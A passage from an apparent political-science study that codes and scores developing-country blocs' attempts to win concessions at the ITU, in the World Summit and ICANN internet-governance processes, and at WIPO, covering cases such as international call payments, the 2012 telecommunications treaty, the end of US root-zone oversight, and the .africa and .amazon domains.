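At Nairobi the developing countries got part of what they wanted. The conference made technical assistance one of the ITU's stated purposes and set up an independent commission under Sir Donald Maitland, a British diplomat, to study why so few telephones were reaching the poorer countries. In *The Missing Link* (1985) the commission reported that nine industrialised countries had three-quarters of the world's 600 million telephones, and that Tokyo had more than all of Africa. It argued that rich countries would gain too, because new networks would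 need equipment and generate calls. The first result was a small centre for telecommunications development, which depended on voluntary contributions and attracted few.

In 1989 the plenipotentiary conference in Nice created a development bureau with the same rank as the ITU's technical organs. In 1992, at an extra conference in Geneva, governments reorganised the agency into the three sectors it still has, for radio, standards and development. The attempt scores 2 because it produced a new programme, ten years after the first request. A coder could defend a 3 because governments amended the ITU's founding treaty to do this, but the amendment changed what the agency does without changing anyone else's conduct.

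The major powers came to accept this demand without a fight. It obliged them only to pay a share of a modest budget, and their equipment makers stood to sell exchanges and cables. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether votes can overcome opposition.

### Payments for international calls

For most of the twentieth century, two telephone companies that exchanged international calls agreed on a price per minute, called the accounting rate, and each earned half of that rate for every minute of the other's calls it completed. At the end of the year, the company that had sent more minutes paid the other the difference. Suppose the accounting rate between an American and an African company is $1.00, Americans make 100 million minutes of calls to the African country, and 40 million minutes come back. The American company then owes 50 cents a minute on the difference of 60 million minutes,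 or $30 million.

Completing a call cost only a fraction of these rates. Americans also called abroad much more than foreigners called them, so American companies paid out more than $5 billion net in 1996. These payments were among the largest sources of hard currency for some poorer governments, and they paid for new lines and much else. The 1988 version of the telecommunications treaty contained the accounting rules, and the ITU study group where governments and companies discussed the rates worked mainly by consensus. The poorer states could therefore keep the rates high without winning a vote, by agreeing only to slow reductions.

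In August 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) acted alone and capped what American companies could pay per minute: 15 cents to high-income countries, 19 cents to middle-income countries and 23 cents to low-income countries. The deadlines ran from January 1999 for the richest countries to January 2003 for those with the fewest telephones. In the example above, the 23-cent cap would cut the payment from $30 million to $13.8 million.

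Scores of foreign governments and telephone companies, many from developing countries, objected that the United States could not rewrite rates that two parties had agreed under an international system. Their lawsuit failed in January 1999, when a federal appeals court in Washington found that the FCC was regulating only American companies. This was legally right, but in practice a foreign company that wanted its largest customer's calls had to accept the lower rate. The ITU study group later recommended its own target rates, which were higher for countries with few telephone lines, but these were voluntary and the FCC did not change its limits to match them.

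The payments dropped quickly, and within about five years American companies were paying less than half as much per minute. The FCC was only partly responsible. Competition was spreading after a 1997 World Trade Organization agreement, and callers were already avoiding expensive routes by using call-back services and then the internet. Rates would have fallen without the FCC, though probably later and with more say for the countries that were losing the money.

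This case counts as a failed block because the bloc lost what it was defending, even though the ITU never adopted the American limits. The United States controlled access to the market the payments came from, and it made the decision in a place where the bloc had no vote.

### The 2012 telecommunications treaty

By the 2000s the 1988 treaty was out of date, and in 2006 governments agreed to hold a conference to revise it, which met in Dubai in December 2012. African and Arab states wanted provisions on fraud, the misuse of telephone numbers and the cost of calls from abroad, and many also wanted clauses on network security and spam. The United States and most European governments were willing to update the treaty as long as it did not cover the internet.

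On the second-to-last night, the chair tested support for a resolution on the ITU's role in the growth of the internet by asking delegations to raise their nameplates. He treated the resolution as adopted, then told a puzzled delegate that there had been no vote. The next day, African states pressed for a line in the preamble recognising member states' "right of access" to international telecommunications services. Several countries supported it because American sanctions had cut them off from some services. Opponents objected that it was a right for governments, not people. Iran asked for a vote, and the line passed by 77 to 33, with a few abstentions.

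The American delegation announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 delegations with the right to vote, 89 signed and 55 did not. China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia signed. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and nearly all of the European Union did not, and neither did India, Kenya, Peru and the Philippines, all members of the Group of 77, some of which said that they needed to consult at home. The majority had won 70 percent of the votes cast for or against, but most of the countries whose companies carried the world's internet traffic did not sign.

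The 2012 treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted it. The 1988 version still applies between those states and the ones that did not. The chair of the latest review recorded in ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) that members disagreed even on whether having two versions is a problem. Some saw no practical difficulty, while others wanted a single text for everyone, as with the Radio Regulations.

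The same review collected conflicting evidence on whether the treaty matters to telephone companies. A group of European states, which wanted the review to end, surveyed operators in their region and found none that used either version of the treaty. A group of former Soviet states, which wanted the treaty revised, found that operators in their region did apply it, sometimes by direct reference in their contracts. Each survey suited the case of the states that presented it, but both can be right, since practice may differ by region. Even if the former Soviet survey is right, the treaty affects only the wording of contracts and national laws in a few regions. Most calls travel under commercial agreements that companies would have signed without the treaty.

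The attempt scores 3 because governments adopted a binding rule that included the bloc's clause. That score is generous, and a strict coder could give it a 1, because the clause does not bind the states that the sponsors most wanted to bind. China backed the demand, but the United States and the European Union did not.

### Powers over the internet and the Doha conference

The demand for a larger ITU role in running the internet has outlasted all of these disputes. It began at the ITU in 1998, when the plenipotentiary conference in Minneapolis passed its first resolutions on internet networks and domain names. Some developing countries, joined by Russia and China, have since argued that governments should jointly make decisions about names, addresses and traffic, which private and technical organisations mostly manage today. The campaign at the World Summit and inside ICANN was separate.

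Few of these efforts have succeeded. In Dubai, Russia, China and several Arab governments proposed treaty language that would have given states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, then withdrew it. The idea that internet companies should pay the networks that deliver their traffic also failed. It had attracted African and Arab governments partly because it would replace lost income from telephone calls. In 2014 India asked the ITU, without success, to work on routing and addressing so that domestic traffic would stay inside national borders. The bloc did obtain a forum in 2011, when the ITU Council set up a working group on internet policy open only to governments. It discusses and reports but has no authority over any network. The forum is enough for a score of 2.

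The most recent contest was over whether to revise the ITU's telecommunications treaty. Under Resolution 146, its standing decision on reviewing the treaty, the ITU has set up three expert groups since 2016, chaired in turn by a Mexican, a Zambian and an Egyptian. The third met six times between October 2023 and January 2026. China and South Africa submitted a joint paper, Ghana wrote in support of a revision, and four African states filed papers together on new technologies. Fifteen European governments and the United States filed papers against a revision. Supporters proposed nearly twenty subjects for it, including satellite constellations, taxation, cybersecurity and AI. Opponents replied that a treaty is too rigid for technology that changes so fast. Members could not agree on whether their mandate allowed them to go through the treaty clause by clause.

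The expert group gave the plenipotentiary conference three options, according to *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026), published by the RCC, the regional organisation of former Soviet states. Governments could suspend the discussion until they agreed on whether to revise the treaty, reconvene the group to try again, or call a new treaty conference with a mandate to revise or annul the text. Under the ITU's rules, a simple majority in Doha could have chosen the third option.

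A group of African countries submitted an amendment to Resolution 146 two days before the conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society campaigned against a new treaty conference, which it thought would repeat the 2012 split and open the way to treaty rules on internet matters. Poorer states also pressed other resolutions, though not as one bloc. The Asia-Pacific group and the Arab states filed separate amendments on the move to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and China filed its own on domain names in non-Latin scripts, according to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*.

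The outcome of the treaty dispute was still not public when the Doha conference closed on 27 November 2026. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain what had happened to the proposals, and the agency restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, as CircleID noted. Gibson's list of priorities from the conference includes submarine cables, affordable connections, emergency systems and the use of radio spectrum on the Moon, but not the treaty. Calling a new treaty conference would have been one of the biggest results of the three weeks, so its absence from the announcements makes it unlikely. Another round of review or a suspension seems more probable. Neither would change the score, because the bloc has already had a forum and neither would give it a rule.

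Table: the six attempts at the ITU.

| Attempt | Demand | Highest outcome level | In force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial claim, 1976 to 1982 | Sovereignty over the geostationary orbit above each state's territory | 1 | The wording on geography is still in the ITU's Constitution. The claim itself has no general recognition |
| Guaranteed orbital positions, 1979 to 1988 | A reserved position for every country | 3 | Yes, with revisions in 2007 and 2019. Few countries have used their position |
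| Development sector, 1982 to 1992 | Development as a core task of the ITU, with its own staff and budget | 2 | Yes |
| Payments for international calls, from 1997 | Keep the high rates that foreign companies paid | 0 (failed block) | No |
| Telecommunications treaty, 2012 | Clauses on access, network security and spam | 3 | Yes, but only among the states that accepted it |
| Powers over the internet, 1998 to 2026 | Authority for governments over names, addresses and traffic, and new treaty talks | 2 | The working group continues. The ITU had not announced a decision on treaty talks when the Doha conference closed |

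## Control of internet names at the World Summit and ICANN

A bloc can call a vote at the ITU, but governments have never had a vote over the internet's names, which developed under contracts between the United States government and a few American institutions. Poorer states have tried to gain a say by negotiating directly with the United States under consensus rules at the World Summit and its later reviews, and by advising ICANN's private board.

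### What ICANN controls

Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .ke, the code for Kenya. A short file called the root zone lists all the top-level domains and the servers that hold the records for each. When a computer looks up a site under .ke for the first time, it queries a root server to find Kenya's servers, then queries those servers to find the site. Almost no one can reach sites under a domain that is missing from the root zone. ICANN decides which domains go into the file and who runs each one, but it has no power over what people publish on websites.

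Until 2016, a domain operator that wanted to change the file sent a request to ICANN, whose staff checked it. The US Department of Commerce then authorised the change, and VeriSign, an American company under contract to the department, edited and distributed the file. The department mostly confirmed that ICANN had followed its own procedures, and it is not known to have removed any country's domain. But governments under American sanctions, such as Iran and Cuba, had no guarantee that it never would.

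Other governments also objected on principle. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), a UN panel, put "unilateral control by the United States Government" first on its list of problems. It also listed practical complaints from poorer countries. Internet providers far from the main networks had to pay the full cost of their international connections, and meetings on internet policy were expensive to attend. The OECD discussed these subjects, but most developing countries were not members.

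### The attempt to move oversight, 2003 to 2005

At the Geneva summit in December 2003, China, Brazil, India, South Africa and many Arab and African governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over supervision of names and addresses. Some of them had the ITU in mind. The United States and most other rich countries wanted to keep the existing system. The summit could not settle the matter, so it asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group that would report before the second meeting, in Tunis.

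The group had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part in a personal capacity, and an Indian chair, Nitin Desai. According to IP-Watch, the United States stayed out so that it would not have to agree to the result. The members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, but not on what should replace the American one. They offered four models:

- A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, would take over the Department of Commerce's functions, and ICANN would answer to it.
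- There would be no new supervisor, though ICANN might give its committee of governments a larger role.
- An International Internet Council would handle policy questions that touched national interests.
- A council of governments would set policy and appoint a committee to supervise a reformed ICANN linked to the UN, and a separate forum would host discussion.

Three of the four proposals in the report of the Working Group on Internet Governance would have ended or diluted the American role. Before the report came out, the United States announced that it had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file, according to CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*. In August the Department of Commerce asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx domain for pornography after complaints from American conservatives. Critics took this as proof that Washington could pressure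 ICANN when it wanted to.

The bloc got unexpected help in September 2005, when the European Union, which had been close to the American position, proposed that governments jointly set principles for names and addresses. The United States lobbied hard against the proposal, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to the foreign secretary of Britain, which held the EU presidency. A subcommittee under Ambassador Masood Khan of Pakistan met seven times between 13 and 15 November, starting from proposals by nine delegations and regional groups, according to its report to WSIS. It reached a deal on the eve of the Tunis summit.

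WSIS's resulting *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) contains something for each side. Governments recognised that they should all have "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". They also agreed that no country should be involved in decisions about another country's domain, which addressed the fear of deletion on paper. But they also recognised that the existing arrangements, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, had "worked effectively". The chapter on internet governance does not mention ICANN.

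Supporters of a transfer to an intergovernmental body thought that no single government, however well it behaved, should have authority over a resource on which every economy depended. Opponents feared that such a body would be slow and would give states that censor the internet influence over it. Neither side could test its prediction. What would happen without a deal decided the outcome, because the American contract would continue and a UN summit had no power to cancel it. The United States therefore only had to refuse concessions, while its opponents needed it to agree to a change.

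The attempt scores 1. China backed the demand, the EU backed a weaker version for about two months, and the United States opposed it throughout.

### A forum without powers

The working group had also recommended a forum where governments, companies and civil society could discuss internet policy on an equal footing, partly because developing countries had nowhere to do this. In Tunis the idea became the main consolation for the states that had lost on oversight. The Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006. Its mandate allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate", but it has "no oversight function" and cannot bind anyone.

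This attempt scores 2, but it provides little evidence about a bloc's power to overcome resistance, because companies, civil society groups and rich governments also liked the forum, and the United States gave up nothing by accepting it. The bloc had wanted more than a forum and had asked for a supervisor, which a researcher who looked only at the forum would miss.

The General Assembly renewed the forum in 2010 and 2015. In December 2025, at the summit's twenty-year review, governments made it a permanent forum of the UN (UN General Assembly, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, 2025). The forum's secretariat had relied mostly on voluntary contributions. A UN official told delegates that the decisions on the forum would cost about $1.4 million and pay for six posts, but that this depended on the UN having the cash (transcript in Digital Watch, *Afternoon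 session*, 2025).

By then the Group of 77 was ambivalent about the forum it had helped to create. In a copy of the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025) that carries the group's edits, it placed a "G77 reserve" on the paragraphs making the forum permanent and calling for a stronger secretariat, a sign that it was not yet ready to accept them. It also preferred that governments "note" rather than "welcome" the spread of national and regional forums. The group was probably ambivalent because some members thought an open forum had become a substitute for the intergovernmental talks they still wanted.

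Late in the negotiations, some states sought a governments-only segment of the forum, as Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) describes, and won a small concession. The final text calls for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", and it is still unclear how much this will differ from what the forum already does. Not all members of the group saw the outcome as a compromise. India praised the permanent forum in its statement, and African governments called the review a victory, according to Kamau's *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* (2025). The UN's new dialogue on AI governance is a similar forum.

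### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Poorer states also wanted money from the summit. President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed a fund to pay for connections and equipment in poor countries. Donor governments did not want a new fund, and in Geneva they agreed only to consider a voluntary one. Senegal, several other governments and a number of cities went ahead without them and set up the Digital Solidarity Fund in Geneva, which opened in March 2005. The Tunis summit welcomed it later that year as "an innovative financial mechanism of a voluntary nature".

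The fund relied on a clause that public bodies could add to their contracts for computer equipment and services. It required the winning supplier to give 1 percent of the contract's value to the fund out of its own profit. Few public buyers adopted the clause, and the large donors did not contribute. The fund closed in 2009.

The attempt scores 2 and lapsed after four years. None of the United States, the EU or China gave it much money. Its supporters could create an institution without the rich states' consent but could not fund it.

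The Digital Solidarity Fund had already closed when the Group of 77 proposed an edit to the 2025 draft that would have had governments agree that "consideration must be given to the creation" of a Digital Solidarity Fund. That wording dates from before the fund opened. Diplomats often reuse old agreed language because nobody can easily object to it, and here this led the group to ask for a study of something its own members had already tried.

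### Enhanced cooperation

Governments in Tunis also agreed on a process of "enhanced cooperation" to let them carry out their roles in international internet policy "on an equal footing". The process excluded day-to-day technical matters, and the Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006.

The phrase survived because each side could read it differently. Many developing countries took it to mean a new place where governments would make policy together. The United States, its allies and the technical organisations pointed to another sentence of the agreement, under which "relevant organizations" were to begin such a process themselves and report on it each year. They took this to mean that ICANN and others were already doing the work and no new body was needed. The text supports both readings, so the argument could go on indefinitely.

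The Secretary-General's consultations produced no institution. In 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 states to take charge of internet policy, but later dropped the idea. The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development then ran two working groups, from 2013 to 2014 and from 2016 to 2018, the second under a Brazilian chair. Both worked by consensus and included companies and civil society as well as governments. Neither agreed on recommendations for carrying out the Tunis text, and nobody has created an enhanced cooperation body since, as BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation* also concludes.

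In 2025 the Group of 77 wanted the twenty-year review to record that any progress on this mandate "has been blocked". The final text instead refers to the second working group and repeats the commitment. In July 2026 governments used almost the same words as that final text in *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation* (2026), a resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council.

This attempt scores 1, though someone could give it a 2 for the working groups. These were temporary committees set up to design a mechanism, and they failed to do so. A demand can evidently stay on the agenda for two decades, and be reaffirmed at every review, without coming any closer to being met.

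### Financing at the 2025 review

The Group of 77 made many financial requests at the 2025 review. CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review* summarises the main one as predictable funding on easier terms than the market offers. In its edits to the draft, the group also repeated the old target that rich countries should give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, asked for a UN mechanism to raise money and monitor progress on digital divides, and welcomed steps towards a global fund for AI training and skills.

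The United States opposed any new financing mechanism, and the EU and others preferred to make better use of existing ones, according to Global Partners Digital. The compromise was an internal task force, which the ITU leads "within existing resources". The task force is to study the gaps and send recommendations to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027.

ITU's *UNGIS Task Force on Strengthening Financial Mechanisms for Digital Development* lists 29 members, all from international organisations such as the World Bank, the WTO and the OECD, and none representing a government. Organisers of a session at the WSIS Forum (2026) addressed their findings to the task force, which was only starting its work.

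India told the General Assembly that the commitments on money and technology were "largely procedural and deferred to future assessments". Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, welcomed the task force but had wanted more. Both regretted the absence of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer countries should bear more of the burden, and India called the omission a "dangerous precedent". The principle comes from environmental law, and its absence shows how hard it was to apply the moral argument of the climate talks to digital policy.

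The financing demands score 1 for now because a task force that can only make recommendations is not a fund or a programme. The score would rise if the task force's report led to one. ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's Overall Review* (2026) notes that governments will next review the whole summit process in 2035. That leaves little prospect of a larger settlement before then.

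### Whether the end of American oversight was a win

American oversight ended on 1 October 2016, when the Department of Commerce let its contract with ICANN lapse. ICANN now decides on changes to the root zone alone, without the department's authorisation, and an affiliate does the clerical work. Organised groups of internet users, companies and governments can jointly remove ICANN's directors.

The simplest argument that the blocs won rests on the order of events. The United States refused to give up its role in 2005, then announced in March 2014 that it would. Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in June 2013 had angered governments that previously tolerated the arrangement. President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil denounced the surveillance at the UN that September. In October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical organisations met in Montevideo and called for a faster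 end to the special American role. Brazil and ICANN then announced a global conference in São Paulo for April 2014, and the American announcement came six weeks before it.

The United States, however, had planned from the start to give up its oversight role. In 1998 the Department of Commerce said it expected to withdraw by the autumn of 2000, but it repeatedly postponed doing so. When it did act, it said it would reject any plan that replaced its role with a government-led or intergovernmental body, which ruled out what the blocs had asked for in 2003. American officials also hoped that withdrawing would weaken the case for UN control, which had gained attention because of the split over the 2012 telecommunications treaty.

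If the United States withdrew partly to head off an intergovernmental takeover, the demand for a takeover influenced it even though the demand failed. The withdrawal seems to have been an American choice that outside pressure brought forward. Snowden's disclosures, Brazil and the technical organisations appear to have mattered more than the Group of 77 as a bloc. Without any of them, the United States might have kept postponing withdrawal for another decade, though nobody can show this.

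Even after the withdrawal, ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American courts and sanctions. In August 2016, while the contract still stood, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let victims of terrorism seize Iran's .ir domain to satisfy judgments against Iran. Iran won the case, but an American court had the power to decide it. In 2018 the Department of Commerce asked the public whether it should reverse the transition, though it never did.

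This count does not treat the United States' withdrawal as a success, because governments as a group never gained the supervisory role they had sought. A coder could instead split the demand into two parts, one for the United States to give up control and one for governments to take over. The first part would score a 4, because the United States withdrew eleven years after the Tunis summit. This is one of the few cases that a reasonable change in coding would move from near the bottom of the scale to the top.

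### How ICANN's committee of governments works

The Governmental Advisory Committee has existed since 1999 and now has more than 180 member governments. It meets at ICANN's public meetings and puts its advice in a communiqué. Members have equal standing at these meetings, but many poorer states attend irregularly, and few send a specialist who stays in the job for long.

ICANN's bylaws require its board to take the Governmental Advisory Committee's advice on public policy into account. If the board decides against the advice, it must give its reasons and try in good faith to find a solution both can accept. If they find none, the board can go ahead, as it did in March 2011 when it approved the .xxx domain although the committee had reported that several governments were emphatically opposed.

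The 2016 transition changed this only slightly. Rejecting consensus advice now takes 60 percent of the full board, or ten of 16 votes, one more than a simple majority.

The other change favoured the United States and its allies. The committee adopted advice by consensus, meaning that no government formally objected, but this was its own working rule, and a majority of governments could have replaced it with majority voting. The Group of 77's members could then have issued advice that the board was obliged to negotiate over. The 2016 bylaws prevented this by giving special weight only to advice adopted without any formal objection. Brazil, Argentina and France were among the governments that protested. The committee also gained a seat among the groups that can jointly overrule the board, but it has no say there when the challenge concerns a decision the board based on the committee's advice.

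A single government can therefore stop a bloc from giving consensus advice, just as it can block a text at a UN summit. When the committee does agree, it can be quite effective at stopping a company's application, because the board can easily reject it. The committee has less leverage when it wants ICANN to create something.

There is no agreed figure for how often the board follows the committee. ICANN publishes the advice and the board's responses item by item, so anyone can attempt a count, but the result would depend heavily on who classified the responses. Much of the advice asks the board to consider, explain or consult, which is easy to accept. In 2011 the board sorted its responses to one long list on new domains by whether its position matched the committee's, matched in principle with some revisions, or did not match. Counting the middle group as acceptance could change the rate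 considerably. The committee also drops advice that it expects a member to veto, and a count of published advice would miss those cases. The four cases below are more informative than a single percentage.

### Domain names in non-Latin scripts

The original domain name system could handle only the unaccented letters a to z, digits and hyphens. By the early 2000s, engineers had found a way to support other scripts without rebuilding the system. Software converts a name in another script into a code made of permitted characters and looks up the code. Russia's .рф, for example, is stored in the root zone as "xn--p1ai", which users never see. At first, though, this worked only for the part of a name before the final dot, so an Egyptian who read only Arabic still had to type Latin letters at the end.

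China, the Arab states and others pressed for complete domain names in their own scripts. The working group reported insufficient progress in 2005, and in Tunis governments committed to advancing multilingual domain names. China did not have to wait, because it ran Chinese-script endings that worked for users inside the country. If other countries had done the same, the internet could have split into separate naming systems, which ICANN had a strong interest in preventing.

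ICANN's board approved a fast procedure for country names in October 2009, after work by the governments' committee and the operators of country domains. In May 2010 the first names in Arabic script entered the root zone, for Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Around sixty such country names now exist. Many email systems and web forms still reject them, and governments were still asking for progress on this in the 2025 UN General Assembly text.

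The attempt scores 3. It took about five years from the Tunis commitment, had China's backing and met no real opposition from the United States. The demand was technical, and meeting it helped ICANN keep a single system, so this is close to the best case for a bloc.

### The .africa domain

In 2011 the African Union asked ICANN to reserve .africa so that it could choose the operator. ICANN refused to reserve the name, but its rules for new domains gave the Union another way to choose the operator. An applicant for a continent's name needed the support of at least 60 percent of the continent's governments and could face no more than one written government objection.

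Two organisations applied to run the .africa domain in 2012. The African Union backed one, a South African registry. Its commission had also written a letter of support for the other, DotConnectAfrica, a private group led by the entrepreneur Sophia Bekele, but had since withdrawn it. African governments filed formal warnings against DotConnectAfrica's application, and in April 2013 ICANN's governmental advisory committee reached consensus against it. ICANN's board rejected the application two months later.

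DotConnectAfrica challenged the decision through independent review, ICANN's own form of arbitration. In July 2015 the panel found that the board had broken ICANN's rules by accepting the committee's objection without checking how the committee had reached it. ICANN resumed its evaluation, and the application failed again, this time because it lacked government support. After further delay from litigation in California, .africa entered the root zone in February 2017, run by the African Union's chosen applicant.

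This attempt scores 3 because ICANN signed a binding contract on the bloc's terms. A stricter coder might choose 2, since ICANN applied an existing rule rather than changing one. No major power opposed the African position, and African governments were nearly unanimous about a name that plainly concerned them.

### The .amazon domain

In 2012 the online retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its equivalents in Chinese and Japanese characters. Brazil and Peru objected, with support from other South American governments, arguing that the name belonged to a region and its peoples. They had little basis for an objection under ICANN's rules, which protected country names and certain other places on official lists that did not include the Amazon.

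The governments therefore needed consensus advice from the committee. They could not get it in April 2013, mainly because the United States would not join. In July the United States announced that it would stay neutral on .amazon and several other disputed names. With no formal objection left, the committee advised the board to reject the .amazon application, and the board did so in May 2014. By then the clothing company Patagonia had withdrawn its application for .patagonia, which Argentina and Chile opposed. Few accounts of bloc bargaining mention this success for the two governments.

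Amazon sought an independent review, and in July 2017 the panel ruled in its favour by two votes to one. The panel accepted that consensus advice carries a strong presumption, but held that the board still had to decide for itself whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse the application, which it had not done. The panel recommended that the board promptly reconsider the application.

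Amazon and the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, which represents the eight Amazon states, then negotiated for nearly two years. Amazon offered to keep culturally sensitive names out of use, to give each government and the organisation one name, and at one point to provide about $5 million in Kindle readers and services. The governments wanted a share in running the domain and did not accept. In May 2019 ICANN's board found Amazon's proposal acceptable, and in September it rejected Colombia's request to reconsider. ICANN and Amazon signed the contract in December 2019.

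This block counts as a success under the rule for blocks because ICANN did not approve the application within five years. The block then lapsed, so it counts as a failure in the stricter rate. The governments delayed Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, for seven years and won some reserved names. They lost because ICANN's appeal system tested the reasons behind their advice, which nobody would have done in a UN consensus body, and because they could not make Amazon share control.

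### Cheaper applications

In 2012, ICANN charged organisations $185,000 to consider an application for their own top-level domain. ICANN's committees for governments and ordinary users, along with groups from developing countries, asked for a lower fee for poorer applicants. ICANN agreed to a reduced fee of $47,000 and set aside $2 million to cover the difference.

Three organisations applied for the discount, and one qualified, the Hong Kong foundation behind .kids. ICANN had published the final terms only weeks before the application window opened, and an applicant that failed the test for support risked losing its place in the whole round. The wider round showed how little a price cut alone could have done. ICANN received 1,930 applications:

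| Region | Applications in 2012 |
|---|---|
| North America | 911 |
| Europe | 675 |
| Asia-Pacific | 303 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 |
| Africa | 17 |

Africa's share was under 1 percent. Running a domain also requires technical staff, an annual fee to ICANN and enough customers, and few businesses in poor countries could expect to profit from it.

For the round that opened in April 2026, ICANN raised the standard fee to $227,000 and offered supported applicants a reduction of 75 to 85 percent, so they would pay about $34,000 to $57,000. It opened the support scheme seventeen months before the main round and planned for about 45 successful applicants. The smallest discount is proportionally almost the same as in 2012. The better timing and larger budget may matter more, but no poorer applicant has yet begun to run a domain through the scheme.

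The attempt scores 2. ICANN created a programme and later improved it, but this has had little effect so far on who owns domains. The United States and the EU did not resist, because helping a few applicants left other governments no worse off.

Table: the nine attempts at the World Summit and ICANN.

| Attempt | Demand | Highest outcome level | In force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of oversight, 2003 to 2005 | An intergovernmental body to supervise names and addresses | 1 | The wording on equal roles stands. American oversight ended in 2016, but no intergovernmental body replaced it |
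| Internet Governance Forum, 2005 to 2006 | A global forum on internet policy | 2 | Yes, and permanent since 2025 |
| Digital Solidarity Fund, 2003 to 2005 | A fund for digital development in poor countries | 2 | No. It closed in 2009 |
| Enhanced cooperation, from 2005 | A mechanism for governments to make internet policy on an equal footing | 1 | The wording stands. Two working groups ended without recommendations |
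| Financing, 2025 | New financing mechanisms for digital development | 1 | A task force is due to report in 2027 |
| Non-Latin domain names, 2005 to 2010 | Complete domain names in other scripts | 3 | Yes |
| .africa, 2011 to 2017 | A domain run by the African Union's chosen operator | 3 | Yes |
| .amazon, 2012 to 2019 | Refusal of Amazon's application | Successful block, lapsed in 2019 | No. Amazon holds the domain, with some names reserved |
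| Cheaper applications, from 2012 | Lower fees for poorer applicants | 2 | Yes, with a larger discount scheme for the 2026 round |

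## Blocking and proposing treaties at the World Intellectual Property Organization

Governments make the decisions at WIPO, whereas at ICANN they could only advise a private board. Developing countries have used WIPO's consensus rule to block treaties they opposed. Treaties they proposed have usually taken many years to adopt, and rich states have often not joined them.

### How a proposal becomes a treaty

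Any member state can put a proposal to one of WIPO's committees, which deal separately with patents, copyright, designs and trademarks, and traditional knowledge. If the committee takes it up, delegates negotiate a draft at one or two meetings a year. The General Assembly, where every member has a seat, then decides whether to call a diplomatic conference, where governments settle and adopt the final text over about two weeks. Signing the treaty only expresses support for it. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified or acceded to it, and each of the two 2024 treaties requires 15.

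Objectors can most easily block a treaty when it is due to move from committee to conference. Governments have discussed a treaty for broadcasters since 1998. In 2007 the Assembly decided to call a conference only after members agreed on the treaty's "objectives, specific scope and object of protection", and they still disagree. According to the South Centre's *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System* (2025), the African Group will not support a conference unless talks on copyright exceptions for libraries, schools and researchers also advance.

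After a conference adopts a treaty, countries that object to it have less power to change the text, but they can limit its reach by refusing to join, as many did with the ITU's 2012 treaty. Fifteen developing countries could bring either of WIPO's 2024 treaties into force without any rich country joining.

### The Stockholm copyright protocol

In 1967 governments met in Stockholm to create WIPO and to revise the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. Many former colonies belonged to the convention because their colonial rulers had joined it. India and several African states wanted cheaper schoolbooks, so they asked for exceptions to the convention's rules.

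The developing countries won most of what they wanted in the treaty text. A protocol to the revised convention allowed them to shorten copyright from 50 years after the author's death to 25, to license translations and reprints without the author's consent, and to limit copyright in works used for teaching and research. British publishers, who sold many books in India and Africa, campaigned against it. The conference had made the protocol an integral part of the revised copyright rules, so governments could not ratify the rules without it. Britain and the other large exporters of books ratified neither, and the new rules never took effect.

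A second conference, in Paris in 1971, replaced the protocol with a much narrower Appendix. It lets a developing country license a translation three years after publication, or sooner for some local languages, and a reprint after three to seven years, depending on the kind of book. The local publisher must first ask the copyright owner, must pay, and generally cannot export the copies. The owner can end the licence by selling an edition at a normal local price.

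The Appendix has bound members of the convention since 1974, so this attempt scores 3. But few governments have made the declaration needed to use it, and hardly any licences are known. The protocol alone would have scored 1, because a treaty that binds no country changes no rule. The same test applies to the other WIPO treaties below.

### The failed revision of the patent convention

The Paris Convention of 1883 lets a government grant a compulsory licence if a patent owner has not made the patented product in the country within three or four years. The licence allows a local firm to make the product without the owner's consent, but the owner can still sell it there too.

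The Group of 77 wanted exclusive licences, which would temporarily bar even the patent owner from using the invention. Its members argued that foreign companies took out patents to protect their imports, without bringing factories or know-how. Companies answered that they could not build a plant in every country, and would bring less technology to countries where the state could license it to a competitor.

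The conference to revise the Paris Convention met in Geneva in 1980, in Nairobi in 1981 and in Geneva again in 1982 and 1984. Delegates spent much of the first session on the voting rule, since earlier revisions had required unanimity and the Group of 77 wanted majority voting. In Nairobi most industrialised countries seemed ready to accept a limited kind of exclusive licence. The United States refused, the others later drew back, and the conference never finished its work.

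The attempt scores 0. The old text remained in force, so American companies kept the patent protection they already had. But they also wanted stronger patents abroad, and after four sessions of deadlock they seemed unlikely to get them at WIPO.

### The treaty on chip designs

A chip's layout, the three-dimensional arrangement of its circuits, is expensive to design and fairly cheap to copy. The United States and Japan, which made most of the world's chips, wanted other countries to protect layouts. Developing countries bought chips and hoped to make some, so they pressed for shorter protection, compulsory licences, and leniency towards buyers who did not know a chip was a copy.

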